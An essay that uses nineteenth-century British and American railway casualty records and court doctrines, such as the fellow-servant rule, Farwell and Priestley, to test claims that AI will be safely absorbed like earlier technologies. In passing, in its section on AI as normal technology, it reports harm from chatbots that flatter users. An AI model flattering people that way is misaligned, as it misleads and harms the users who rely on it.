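# Who bore the harm as railways became normal, and what that predicts for AI

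## The claim that new technologies are safely absorbed, and why railways test it

Railways brought steam power from mines and mills into daily life in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, first in Britain and then, on a much larger scale, in the United States. They killed and maimed people from the start, but by the early twentieth century train journeys were ordinary. Writers on technology often treat this as the usual pattern, in which a new machine frightens people and hurts some of them, and after a while everyone learns to live with it. More generally, the safe absorption claim is that new technologies become acceptably safe as societies gain experience with them.

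The claim now comes up often in arguments about AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expects society to adapt to AI as it did to cars, Boak reported in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (2026). Huang said people once described cars as killers of children, and then the world built sidewalks and crosswalks and stopped children from playing in the streets. All three changes concern where people on foot may go, and none changed the car. Children lost the street as a place to play, and his example doesn't include how many of them died before there were crosswalks.

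Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market Mercatus Center, has put the idea most broadly. In Technology Liberation Front's *Muddling Through* (2014), he describes how people adjust to each disruptive technology through new habits, social pressure, practical fixes and occasional legal remedies. "We prevailed and prospered", he wrote in a later book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016). Thierer also reports an objection from the critic Michael Sacasas, that people getting used to a change does not prove it was harmless. He calls this "undoubtedly true", but doubts that the two sides could ever agree on a standard for judging. He may be right about privacy or manners, but physical danger can be judged by counting deaths.

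### Three versions of the claim

The claim that societies learn to live safely with technology can mean three different things, and the railway record might support one and refute another. In the experience version, danger falls by itself as makers and users get better at what they already do. In the response version, it falls because markets punish dangerous firms and governments regulate them. The long-run version is only that danger eventually falls and the gains outweigh the losses, whatever happens to the people alive during the change.

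Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, stated the experience version plainly in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says jet engines became reliable because engineers fine-tuned them for decades, with no separate department for engine safety, since "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He argues that AI needs no special safety provisions either, saying "you need to make better AI systems, and they will be safe". Huang made a related argument on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*, he said that the extra power of new models was going into reasoning and self-correction.

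LeCun used the jet engine example again at a conference in July 2025. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. According to the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance must also go through testing and government authorisation. LeCun was conceding much of Thompson's point. If inspectors oversaw the decades of fine-tuning, the jet engine is poor evidence that experience alone makes a technology safe.

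A second difficulty with the example is that "better" and "safer" coincide when the failure that hurts people also hurts the owner. An airline whose engine explodes loses its aircraft and its reputation along with its passengers. For much of the nineteenth century, American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers, and a trainman (a railway worker who rode, braked, coupled or shunted trains) often had to guide the link in by hand as the cars came together. These couplers crushed workers' hands, but a railway could become much better at moving freight without preventing those injuries.

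Defenders of the claim like to recall foolish fears, but these are weak evidence that new technologies were absorbed safely. LeCun mentions the belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour, and Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* describes an Ohio school board that called the steam railroad "a device of Satan". The blogger algon33, who thinks most such innovations were worth it on balance, points out that many old warnings came true, including the one that machines would put textile workers out of work. On the railways, the fear about breathing was wrong, but boilers burst and trains collided.

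The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting "a process of iterative refinement" in which mistakes "may hurt some people" without wiping out humanity. On Fridman's podcast, he made a long-run argument using the printing press, saying that nobody today would call its overall effect negative, even though it brought Europe 200 years of religious conflict. He is probably right, but the long-run benefit would have been little comfort to people in Germany in 1620, during the Thirty Years' War.

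### Normal technology, and the case against taking comfort from it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most careful defence of the response version. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In a later guide on their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They admit that the spread of AI companions, and some of the harm from chatbots that flatter users, surprised most observers.

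Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for accidents on the developers and deployers of AI systems. They think market forces will often give these firms enough reason to take care, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They say races to the bottom on safety, in which careful companies lose business to careless ones, are extremely common in history, and list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each case, they argue, companies could leave others to bear the harm, and neither customers nor workers could easily judge the danger. They argue that "the race goes away" once regulation makes firms bear the cost, through inspection, liability or honest labelling.

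Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, had the best safety results and the most commercial success, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies is a small sample, and because regulators could revoke licences, it is hard to tell how much the market disciplined these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample, since people cannot easily trace its harms to the product and regulators have been slow. They add that in the early decades of the car, nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

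Railways do not appear on their list of past races, which makes them a useful check on the theory. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, railway danger should have fallen early where accidents were conspicuous and expensive for the company. Where victims bore the loss, it should have stayed high until the law changed. Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how long that would take. They acknowledge that the Industrial Revolution brought "harsh working conditions, exploitation, and inequality", and they treat these as a precedent that should worry people about AI.

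The Brookings piece likewise treats the "policy and regulatory response" as crucial to how much harm a technology does. It draws the lesson from railroad history that governments should regulate effects, such as rates and worker safety, and leave the tracks and switches alone. But Congress also regulated equipment directly, in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required American railroads to fit automatic couplers and power brakes, among other things. The Brookings piece also raises the concern that while older technologies spread slowly enough for governments to catch up, AI may not.

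David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, accepted the comparison with earlier technologies in a 2026 post but did not find it reassuring. He does not dispute the long-run gains, but argues that the two largest transitions left most of the people directly caught up in them worse off. Farming brought more food but, by his reckoning, about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry brought closer to a century of harm, including a rise in mortality in the growing towns. He allows that vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and bicycles helped people almost at once, but thinks technologies that reorganise production or give some group more power tend to favour people who are already powerful. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the same delay in pay. Output per worker rose early in the Industrial Revolution while real wages stood still, and mechanised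 weaving ruined the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom worked 18 hours a day for collapsing wages.

Manheim considered a future in which superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and transhumanists, who hope to transform human life through technology, agree that things have turned out at least moderately well. He gave a probability of about 67 per cent that people would still widely agree that AI had done clear net harm for some period along the way. He does not hold this view very confidently, and his evidence is thin. His two main cases are the ones that suggested the theory to him, and he found more examples by asking ChatGPT what he admits was a leading question.

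The commenters who answered him mostly argued from the role of institutions. One pointed out that oil has ruined weakly governed states but enriched Norway, and suggested that a society with working democratic institutions might likewise avoid the mistakes of the nineteenth century, though he or she had little confidence that it would. Another objected that cities were deadly and children worked long before factories, so part of the harm is older than industry, and that electricity and telephones arrived much more smoothly. Manheim doubted the Norwegian example because oil makes up a smaller share of Norway's economy than of the economies it damaged. He agreed that institutions matter, and he credited regulation with stopping the worst industrial abuses. Kishtainy also thinks governments now have tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century, if they have the political will to use them.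 Both sides accept that institutions can reduce harm, but they disagree about how soon institutions act, which can be checked for railways because the dates are recorded.

### The railways and the people they endangered

The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in the north of England in 1825. The Liverpool and Manchester, which joined two large towns with steam passenger trains, followed in September 1830. On its opening day, a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson, who had climbed down onto the track. Britain had more than 6,000 miles of line by 1850 and about 20,000 by 1914. In the United States, the Baltimore and Ohio began carrying passengers in 1830, and the country had about 9,000 miles of line in 1850 and 30,000 in 1860. The first transcontinental route opened in 1869. By 1900, the network exceeded 190,000 miles and the railroads employed about a million people.

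Railways left a fuller record than most technologies of their era, because governments collected accident returns and courts published their judgments. They also exposed very different people to the same machinery. Builders dug the cuttings and tunnels, often for a contractor, which made it less clear who was liable if they were hurt. Employees worked on and around moving trains every day, and trainmen worked closest to them. Passengers bought tickets and could sometimes choose another line. Their deaths received heavy newspaper coverage, though they were a small minority of the dead. Railways also endangered people on or beside the line, including carters at level crossings, neighbours, children, and walkers who used the track as a footpath. Railway statistics counted many of these people as "trespassers", meaning people on the line without permission.

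### Counting harm and paying for it

Suppose a railway employs 50,000 people and 100 of them die at work in a year. Twenty years later it employs 300,000 and 300 die. The number of deaths has tripled, but the fatality rate, which is deaths divided by exposure, has halved, from two per thousand workers a year to one. Someone taking the job now faces half the risk, even though three times as many families lose somebody each year.

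Death rates depend on what the deaths are divided by. For passengers, the measure is usually miles travelled. The rate for trespassers often can't be calculated, because nobody recorded how many people walked the tracks. Averages can also mislead. If a railway hires thousands of clerks, the death rate for "employees" drops even though brakemen die as often as before.

Who paid for an injury depended on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. In the railway age an injured worker usually had to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not anyone was careless. The difference matters most in accidents like the one that opens The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*. Angelo Guira, a teenager in a steel factory, pulled a lever to clear red-hot pipes from a trough. One day a second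 pipe came out of the furnace before he had cleared the first, struck it, and drove it through his body. His family's claim could depend on whether he was slow or the welder was quick under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability.

When the company owes nothing, the loss falls on the injured man, his relatives, or any charity that takes them in. This is an externalised cost: harm that a business causes and someone else pays for. It also affects what the business buys. If a safer coupler costs $50 a car and prevents $80 worth of harm to workers, a railway that pays for none of that harm loses $50 by fitting it, while one that pays for all of it gains $30. The first railway might still pay through wages if workers know the danger and can refuse the job, because it then has to offer more to get them. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. Wage records can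 help show whether trainmen received it.

That leaves four questions for the railway evidence. Did the rate of harm fall, or did people only get used to the danger? For which of the exposed groups did it fall, and how much later for some than for others? Who bore the harm in the meantime? And did it fall because of engineering that the owners wanted anyway, the fear of losing customers, the cost of lawsuits, or an act of Parliament or Congress?

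## Casualty counts: who was killed and injured on the railways

Two government bodies kept the counts that show whether railway danger fell, and for whom. British railway companies reported accidents to the Board of Trade, the ministry that oversaw railways, which was publishing yearly totals by the 1850s. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railway rates, published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890. Cain's *Railroad injuries and fatalities* starts the standard American series in 1890 and counts passengers, employees, trespassers and other persons separately.

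The economic historian Mark Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001) that only fragments of information about American railway casualties survive from before the 1880s, because "contemporaries cared little about it". JF Ptak Science Books (2008) describes a table for 1880 that lists 2,541 deaths, including more than 900 employees and 123 passengers. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, prints figures from a trade magazine, the *Railroad Gazette*, that average only 562 deaths a year from 1883 to 1892. The magazine was probably counting little besides train wrecks, since American railways did not become four times safer in three years. Steam trains had been running in the United States for almost sixty years when the ICC began its work, and nobody knows how the fatality rate changed in that time.

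### Who died

The table below combines the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856, the ICC figures for 1903 reprinted in Hopkins and Bond's *Railway Accidents*, and a comparison that a minister gave the British Parliament (Hansard, 1914).

| Country and year | Passengers killed | Railway workers killed | Others killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1856 | 27 | 142 | 112 | 281 |
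| United Kingdom, 1911 | 106 | 390 | 359 | 855 |
| Germany, 1911 | 115 | 563 | 337 | 1,015 |
| United States, 1903 | 355 | 3,606 | 5,879 | 9,840 |
| United States, 1911–12 | 353 | 3,282 | 6,850 | 10,485 |

Each group's share of the deaths is more useful than the totals, which partly reflect the size of each network and, in some countries, include only victims who died within 24 hours. Passengers made up about one in eight of the British dead in 1911 and one in thirty of the American dead. Workers were close to half of the dead in Britain. In the United States, the largest group was people who were neither passengers nor workers.

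Passengers seem to have gained most from better train operation. According to Hansard (1913), collisions involving passenger trains killed 12 passengers in the United Kingdom in 1875 and two in 1912, though comparing two single years proves little because one bad wreck can kill dozens. Passengers also continued to die in other ways. The Wellingborough & Kettering News' *The Railway Death-Rate* reported that 118 passengers died on British railways in 1890, and that the Board of Trade held only 18 of them blameless. The Board attributed most of the other deaths to the passengers' own lack of caution.

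The Board of Trade had long used the same phrase for workers. Relying on the companies' reports, it attributed 112 of the 142 worker deaths in 1856 to the men's "own misconduct or want of caution". Twelve of those 112 men were crushed between buffers or run over while coupling or uncoupling moving vehicles. Yet in the same report, the Board's railway department called the British method of coupling defective and a frequent cause of accidents.

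In the United States, the word "trespasser" had a similar effect. The fullest account is *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913), an ICC commissioner's address to a meeting of engineers. American railways killed 163,171 people between 1890 and 1909, and 86,733 of them, or 53 per cent, were trespassers. Trespasser deaths averaged about 4,000 a year up to 1904 and almost 5,300 a year after that. Two-thirds of the trespassers killed in the later period were on the line away from any road crossing, where being hit by a train was usually fatal. McChord wanted the United States to make walking on the tracks a crime, as England did. *The Railroad Death Rate*, a newspaper item on the 1904 returns, presumed that the railways bore no responsibility for trespassers.

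Road crossings, which worried the public more, killed 4,261 people in those five later years. The ICC also classed about a quarter of those killed as trespassers. In Britain, level crossings killed 28 people in 1856 and 83 in 1890, when 252 people died trespassing.

### Why American freight trains killed so many trainmen

To join two cars with a link-and-pin coupler, a trainman stood in the gap between them while one rolled towards the other. Each car had a slotted iron bar at its end. He lifted the link that hung from one bar, steered it into the slot of the other, and dropped a pin through. He had to get his hand clear before the bars met. If the bars sat at different heights, as they often did on cars from different companies, one could slide past the other and let the car bodies close on him. To uncouple the cars, he had to go back between them and pull out the pin.

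By McChord's figures, this work killed 433 American railway employees and injured 11,277 in 1893. McDonald's count for the same year, 310 dead and 8,753 injured, covers only trainmen. McDonald adds that people often judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost, and that makers of artificial limbs aimed their advertising at railwaymen.

Braking killed more trainmen than coupling did. Most freight cars had only hand brakes. To slow a train, brakemen moved along the roofs of the swaying cars and set the brakes one by one, even at night and in ice. Some fell, and others hit low bridges. In 1903, falls from moving trains killed 440 American trainmen, and coupling cars killed 211.

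British trainmen faced these dangers less often. Aldrich's explanation begins with geography: distances in America were vast and towns were few, so its railways mostly hauled freight, and freight trains needed far more coupling and braking than passenger trains. Traffic was also thin and wages high, which pushed companies to save on both construction and labour. They built cheaply and installed few signals, and the result was more derailments and collisions. Aldrich also blames American law, which made accidents cheap for employers. He sets out the difference in deaths per thousand workers per year:

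| Deaths per thousand workers per year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, any cause: Britain | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All workers, any cause: United States | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| Trainmen, any cause: Britain | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Trainmen, any cause: United States | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Trainmen, coupling: Britain | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Trainmen, coupling: United States | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
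| Trainmen, braking: United States | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |

The British trainmen here are guards, brakemen and shunters. "Braking" covers falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions. Aldrich marks the American coupling and braking figures for 1889 with a note that he does not explain. The coupling figure equals the 1893 rate in McDonald's data (310 deaths among 179,636 trainmen), so it may be for 1893 instead of 1889.

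American soft-coal mining, a notoriously dangerous trade, killed 2.52 men per thousand a year in the early 1890s. The death rate among American trainmen in 1889 was more than three times as high.

Death rates for railway workers fell faster in Britain than in the United States between 1889 and 1901. The rate fell by 22 per cent for all British railway workers and by almost half for British trainmen, compared with 6 per cent for all American railway workers. In 1889 an American trainman was twice as likely to die at work as a British one, and by 1901 more than three times as likely. Coupling accidents do not explain the widening gap, because by 1901 they killed trainmen at nearly the same rate in both countries.

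Aldrich writes that risks to American trainmen had fallen dramatically by 1900, and his table supports this for coupling and braking. But all other causes together killed 2.81 trainmen per thousand in 1895 and 4.54 in 1901. The 1895 figure makes the railways look safer than usual, because that year fell in a depression and they employed 12 per cent fewer trainmen than in 1893. Even so, collisions and derailments clearly offset much of the gain from safer couplers and brakes. In 1903 they killed 648 trainmen, almost exactly as many as coupling and falls together. McDonald puts a trainman's odds of dying at work at one in 115 in 1893, the year Congress passed the law requiring the new equipment. Hopkins and Bond put them at one in 123 ten years later.

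For Britain, Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* gives 102,117 people at work on open lines in June 1856. With 142 workers killed that year, the fatality rate was 1.4 per thousand. Some of the 142 worked for contractors, however, and including the 36,473 people then building new lines lowers the rate to 1.0. Aldrich's figure for 1889 is 1.14, which is within that range. So the British returns show no clear fall in workers' risk over those 33 years, although the railways had plenty of chances to learn, and then a marked fall over the next twelve. Companies may have left out more deaths in 1856 than in 1889, in which case the early rate was higher and the returns hide some improvement.

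### The peak of 1907, and rates that fall while deaths rise

American railways killed more people in 1907 than in any other year. Aldrich (2010), in *Death Rode the Rails*, puts the toll at nearly 12,000, which made railways the largest cause of violent death in the country. A November 1907 report, preserved in NW Mailing List's *Railroads in 1907* (2008), gives the ICC's figure as 5,000. The ICC's bulletin counted only passengers and employees on duty, which left out more than half of the dead. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* recommends the appendixes of Aldrich's book as the best statistics on the subject.

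Workers' risk then fell, with interruptions. The bulletin figures in *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* imply 2.5 deaths per thousand employees in 1907 and 1.8 in 1908, when railways cut 236,000 jobs. The rate had risen to 2.2 by 1910, and Aldrich dates the steady decline from that year. It was just under 1.0 in 1923 and 0.5 in 1931.

Passenger deaths can rise while the risk per mile falls. In 1903 American railways killed 355 passengers, one for every 58.9 million passenger-miles, so passengers must have travelled about 20.9 billion miles. If the railways had carried half as much traffic in some earlier year and killed 250 passengers, the rate would have been one death for every 41.8 million passenger-miles.

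1. Deaths rose from 250 to 355, an increase of 42 per cent.
2. Miles travelled per death rose from 41.8 million to 58.9 million, so the risk of travelling one mile fell by 29 per cent.

Railways were killing far more passengers than before, even though a journey had never been safer, so a campaigner for safety laws and a railway's president could both argue their case truthfully.

The earlier year in that example is invented, but the same thing happened among American railway workers. Between 1902 and 1910 the number of employees killed rose from 2,793 to 3,778, or 35 per cent, while their death rate fell from 2.35 to 2.22 per thousand. Both figures were higher in 1907 than in 1902, so choosing the years can help someone show either progress or the lack of it.

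The passenger's risk did not fall steadily either. *Accidents* calculates from the 1904 figures that one passenger died for every 49.7 million passenger-miles, so the risk per mile had grown by almost a fifth in a year. A single journey still carried very little danger. At the 1904 rate, a passenger riding day and night at 40 miles an hour would travel for 142 years on average before being killed. (*Accidents* gives 142 years as the time to reach an even chance of being killed, but that would take about 98.) Trainmen were in much more danger. At the 1903 rate, a man who did the job for twenty years had about a 15 per cent chance of dying at work.

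### Injuries and the limits of the counts

Injury figures are much less reliable than death figures, because a company could leave out a crushed hand more easily than a death. The British returns for 1856 list 142 dead railway workers and only 80 injured ones. In the United States in 1903, companies reported about 17 injured employees for every one who died. The definitions differed, but no railway kills more workers than it injures, so the British companies must have left out nearly all the injuries in 1856.

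Casualty totals also depended on which accidents officials included. *A Board of Trade return* for 1906 lists 7,204 people injured by the movement of traffic in the United Kingdom. Another 13,211 were injured on railway premises in accidents not caused by trains. Including these accidents nearly triples the number of injuries but raises deaths by only 73, from 1,169 to 1,242.

At the end of that year the Board of Trade changed its definition of a non-fatal injury. Anderson (2021), in *Unions and compensating wage differentials for workplace accident risk*, found that reported non-fatal accidents rose by 33 per cent the following year. To limit the effect of the new definition, he counted only injuries that broke or severed part of a worker's body, and those still rose by 13.7 per cent. The new definition probably caused most of the jump. Some of the rest may have been a real increase, but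 clerks who had just been told to report more may also have reported broken bones more consistently.

The American series has a similar break in 1910, when the ICC changed its rules for reporting employees' injuries, so the figures before and after that date are not comparable. Injury figures are not comparable across countries either. According to Hansard, the United Kingdom recorded any accident that kept a railwayman off work for one day, the United States required an absence of three of the ten days after the accident, and Germany required fourteen days.

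Some gaps were deliberate. McChord told the engineers that railway officials often seemed to think it their duty to withhold facts that might hurt the company in court, and that some companies had a settled policy of giving the ICC as little information as possible. Figures could also differ without any concealment. For 1903, the ICC's annual statistics give 355 passengers killed, while the figures from its accident bulletins give 442. Hopkins and Bond warn against comparing the two, because the bulletins came from monthly reports and the annual statistics from the companies' yearly ones.

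If reporting improved over time, the recorded figures understate how much safer the work became. McDonald mentions a trade magazine that made this argument in 1910 to explain why coupling casualties had not dropped further. By McChord's count, coupling deaths fell from 433 in 1893 to 209 in 1911, and injuries from 11,277 to 2,966, while the number of cars and locomotives nearly doubled. The magazine's argument is plausible, and it favours the safe absorption claim. But if early reporting was poor, the first generations of railway workers also suffered more than the records show.

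### The people who built the lines

The official casualty counts give little information about the people who built the railways. Galton's tables list 188,177 people building new lines in May 1848, at the height of the British railway boom, more than three times the number working on lines already open. Four years later there were 35,935. The Board of Trade's report for 1856 combines contractors' men and the companies' own in one total, so it gives no separate death rate for builders. If all 142 workers who died that year had been building new lines, the recorded death rate among the 36,473 builders would have been 3.9 per thousand. The actual recorded rate must be lower, since many of the 142 died coupling, shunting or riding trains.

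## Court decisions: which victims could make a railway pay

An injured passenger or a brakeman's widow could make a railway pay only by suing or threatening to sue. When the first lines opened, no statute set out what railways owed to the people they hurt, so judges worked it out from the common law, the rules that English and American courts had built up through earlier decisions. According to American Heritage's *Suing The Railroad*, railroads were involved in nearly half of the negligence cases that American courts decided up to 1896.

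The common law had long made employers liable for harm that their employees did to strangers in the course of their work, a principle called *respondeat superior*. A railway company can be careless only through the people it employs, so without this principle hardly anyone could have sued one successfully. But in three cases between 1837 and 1842, judges in England, South Carolina and Massachusetts decided that the principle did not protect a company's own workers.

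### The butcher's van, the fireman and the engineer

The English case concerned a butcher's van, not a railway. Charles Priestley, nineteen, worked for a Lincolnshire butcher named Thomas Fowler, who sent him out in May 1835 with a load of mutton in a van driven by another employee, William Beeton. *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence* (Stein, 2003) reconstructs the journey from newspaper reports. The load was so heavy that four horses refused to pull it. Beeton told Fowler that he ought to be ashamed of sending it out, and Fowler called him a damned fool. South of Peterborough the front axle gave way, and about 200 kilograms of mutton fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh and dislocating his shoulder. He lay at an inn for nineteen weeks, and his treatment cost his father £50. A jury awarded him £100.

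In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger, who gave the judgment, knew of no earlier case in which a servant had sued a master, and he concluded that the court was free to consider the consequences of allowing one. He warned that a footman could sue over the coachman's drunkenness, a damp bed made up by the chambermaid, or the cook's dirty copper pans. He added that a servant could refuse dangerous work and usually knew the danger as well as the master did, and he thought a right to sue would make servants less careful.

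The facts did not fit this reasoning well. Beeton had spotted the danger and told Fowler. The trial judge had told the jurors to ask whether Fowler knew the van was overloaded, and they found for Priestley. Abinger got round this by reading the written claim narrowly, since it did not allege that Fowler knew. Nor did anyone at the trial blame a fellow worker. Stein therefore argues that English judges created the fellow-servant rule, which British lawyers called common employment, only in 1850, in *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway*. They held that a worker accepts the risk of a colleague's carelessness, provided that the employer has taken reasonable care to hire competent people. Munsell (2025), in *Bad Precedent*, instead criticises Abinger for ignoring *respondeat superior*, which English judges had applied since at least 1676.

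James Murray, the second fireman on a locomotive, brought the first American case in South Carolina. According to Quimbee's *Murray v. South Carolina Railroad Co*, the crew saw a horse near the track, and Murray told the engineer to stop. The engineer shut off the steam late and never ordered anyone to put on the brake. Murray lost a leg in the accident, and in 1841 most of the state's judges rejected his claim. They compared the railway to a ship, whose owner did not have to compensate a sailor for the captain's mistakes.

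Judge O'Neall, who had tried the case, dissented in *Murray v. South Carolina Railroad*. He accepted that Murray had taken on the ordinary risks of the job, but he counted only accidents that ordinary prudence could not prevent as ordinary risks. The company had also put Murray under the engineer's command, so Murray had to rely on the engineer for his safety. O'Neall thought policy questions belonged to the legislature. But he argued that if judges were going to consider policy, they should expect railways to take more care when they had to pay for more of the harm.

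Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester. On 30 October 1837 his passenger train ran off the line at Newton, Massachusetts, because a switch was in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed his right hand. *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842) records the facts both sides agreed on. Farwell earned two dollars a day, the usual wage for engine drivers and more than he had earned as a machinist. He knew the switchman, Whitcomb, who had a good record. The company denied that Whitcomb had been careless, but let the court assume he had been so that it could decide whether the company would then be liable.

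Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw, the most influential state judge of his time, decided that it did not. His argument has four steps.

1. Employers answer for their servants' carelessness towards strangers. Farwell was not a stranger, because he had a contract with the company, and any right to payment had to come from that contract.
2. The contract did not mention accidents, so the court had to decide what it implied. Anyone who takes a job takes on its ordinary dangers, and the law presumes that the wage reflects them. Careless colleagues are one of those dangers.
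3. Courts should place a loss on whoever can best prevent it. An innkeeper can guard luggage better than sleeping guests can. Workers can watch each other, report anyone who is careless, and leave if the employer does nothing. This will keep them safer than a right to sue.
4. Farwell's lawyer had objected that a driver cannot watch a switchman in another department. Shaw answered that no court could draw a workable line between departments. Two men at separate fires in one smithy may work independently, while men hundreds of feet apart in a ropewalk may be making the same rope.

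Farwell's loss therefore had to "rest where it first fell", unless he could recover damages from Whitcomb. As a switchman, Whitcomb was unlikely to have enough money to pay for a lost hand.

### Did the wage pay for the risk, and could workers watch each other?

Shaw's argument about wages rests on a legal presumption, and his only evidence for it was Farwell's own pay. The agreed facts do not record how much less a machinist earned, or how much of the difference paid for skill and responsibility rather than danger. *Slaves as Fellow Servants* (Finkelman, 1987) cites the lawyer Charles Warren, who objected in 1895 that employers did not set wages according to risk. Finkelman adds that workers in large companies rarely bargained over pay.

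Even if wages did rise with danger, that would not give a court a reason to choose one rule over the other, because wages could have adjusted to either. Shaw wrote that railways owed passengers the strictest care "and they are paid accordingly", meaning that fares covered the cost. If companies had been liable for workers' injuries, they could likewise have offered slightly lower wages and compensated the men who got hurt. Without that compensation, every driver gets the same extra pay, but one who loses a hand needs far more. So the case for Shaw's rule depends on his claim that workers could protect themselves.

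None of the three cases supports that claim. Beeton complained to his employer, and the van set off anyway. Murray told the engineer to stop, and the engineer was slow to do so. As Finkelman points out, Farwell could have checked on the switchmen only by stopping his train at every switch. Shaw also assumed that employers would act on a warning. Tomlins's *A Mysterious Power* (1988) gives a counterexample from the same railroad. Eight of its brakemen died between 1845 and early 1859, and after one especially bad accident in January 1848 the directors asked a committee what it would cost to raise every bridge on the line. Tomlins found no sign that they did anything more.

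The case for Shaw is stronger than this suggests. Witt (1998), in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, argues that skilled workers in the nineteenth century often did control how they did their jobs, and that the rule partly reflected their independence. A brakeman and an engineer on the same train could help keep each other safe. But Shaw applied the rule to everyone on the payroll, and Witt notes that he showed little interest in how much workers' power to prevent accidents varied between workplaces.

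Shaw's own hypothetical weakens the argument further. He imagined one company owning the track and another the trains. An engineer hurt by the track company's switchman might then be able to sue that company, because the engineer would be a stranger to it. This engineer could see no more of the switch than Farwell could, and would have a claim only because two companies had divided the business.

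The rule still spread quickly. By 1855 the Indiana judges in *Madison & Indianapolis Railroad v. Bacon* described the authorities as almost unanimous, with Ohio the main exception. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Keen* (1874), the Illinois Supreme Court cleared a company over the death of a brakeman in a boiler explosion, because the carelessness was the engineer's. The Arkansas Supreme Court applied the rule in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Shackelford* in 1883. Judges who disliked the rule tended to make exceptions to it instead of rejecting it. In South Carolina, the judges in *Boatwright v. Northeastern R* treated a train's conductor as the company's representative, so a trainman could sue over the conductor's mistakes, but they kept the rule for engineers and couplers.

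### How three defences worked together

The fellow-servant rule covered only accidents caused by a colleague. Shaw had left open whether a worker could sue if the company supplied a bad engine, bad track or an incompetent switchman, and later courts allowed such suits. Companies then relied on two other defences. Assumption of risk meant that a worker who knew about a danger and kept working had accepted it. Contributory negligence meant that a victim who was even partly at fault recovered nothing. English judges had applied the contributory negligence rule since at least 1809, when a man who rode fast into a pole that someone had left across a road lost his case because he could have seen it. Witt reports that lawyers later called the three defences the "unholy trinity".

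Suppose a brakeman lost a hand while coupling two freight cars whose drawbars sat at different heights. If a repairman had failed to fix one of them, the company could blame a fellow servant. If the company had bought mismatched cars, it could argue that the brakeman had assumed the risk, having handled such cars for years. If he had been slow to pull his hand away, it could argue that he was negligent himself. If he answered the second defence by saying he had not noticed the mismatch, he supported the third by admitting that he had not looked.

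If a jury had blamed a dead worker for his own death, as the Board of Trade often did, his family's claim would have ended. The Boston and Worcester raised this defence by alleging that Farwell had been negligent, and a jury would have had to decide the question if Shaw had ruled against the company.

### Passengers, neighbours and trespassers

Passengers stood in a much stronger position. During the argument in Priestley's case, Abinger explained that a passenger pays to travel safely and has no means of knowing how the coach is built or loaded. Shaw gave a similar reason, and his court soon applied it to railways. Mrs McElroy was injured on the Nashua and Lowell when a switchman employed by another company mismanaged a switch. In *McElroy v. Nashua & Lowell Railroad* (1849), the court held the railway that had taken her fare liable, because it had to see that the switch was properly built,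 attended and managed before carrying anyone over it. Seven years earlier, the same court had denied Farwell compensation for the hand he lost through a switchman's carelessness.

Passengers had to prove negligence. In *Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869), an English passenger lost his case because nobody could have detected the flaw in the wheel that broke. Luggage and freight had more protection, since a carrier had to pay for lost goods even if nobody was careless, with exceptions such as acts of God. In 1841, O'Neall asked whether the law should favour a man's goods over his person. Passengers' own carelessness could also defeat their claims, as it did for many who died getting on or off moving trains.

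People who lived beside the line could sue as strangers, so the fellow-servant rule didn't affect them. But steam engines threw out sparks however carefully the crew ran them, and English judges decided in *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway* (1860) that a company that Parliament had authorised to run locomotives did not have to pay for fires unless it was negligent. In *McCready v. South Carolina Rail Road* (1848), the Court of Appeals of South Carolina also distinguished fires that happen despite proper care from other fires. Even when the company was at fault, judges could limit the damages. American Heritage describes a fire that a Pennsylvania Railroad coal tender started at a depot and that burned several blocks. The jury made the company pay for all of it, but the court limited its liability to the nearest buildings because it considered the link to the others too remote.

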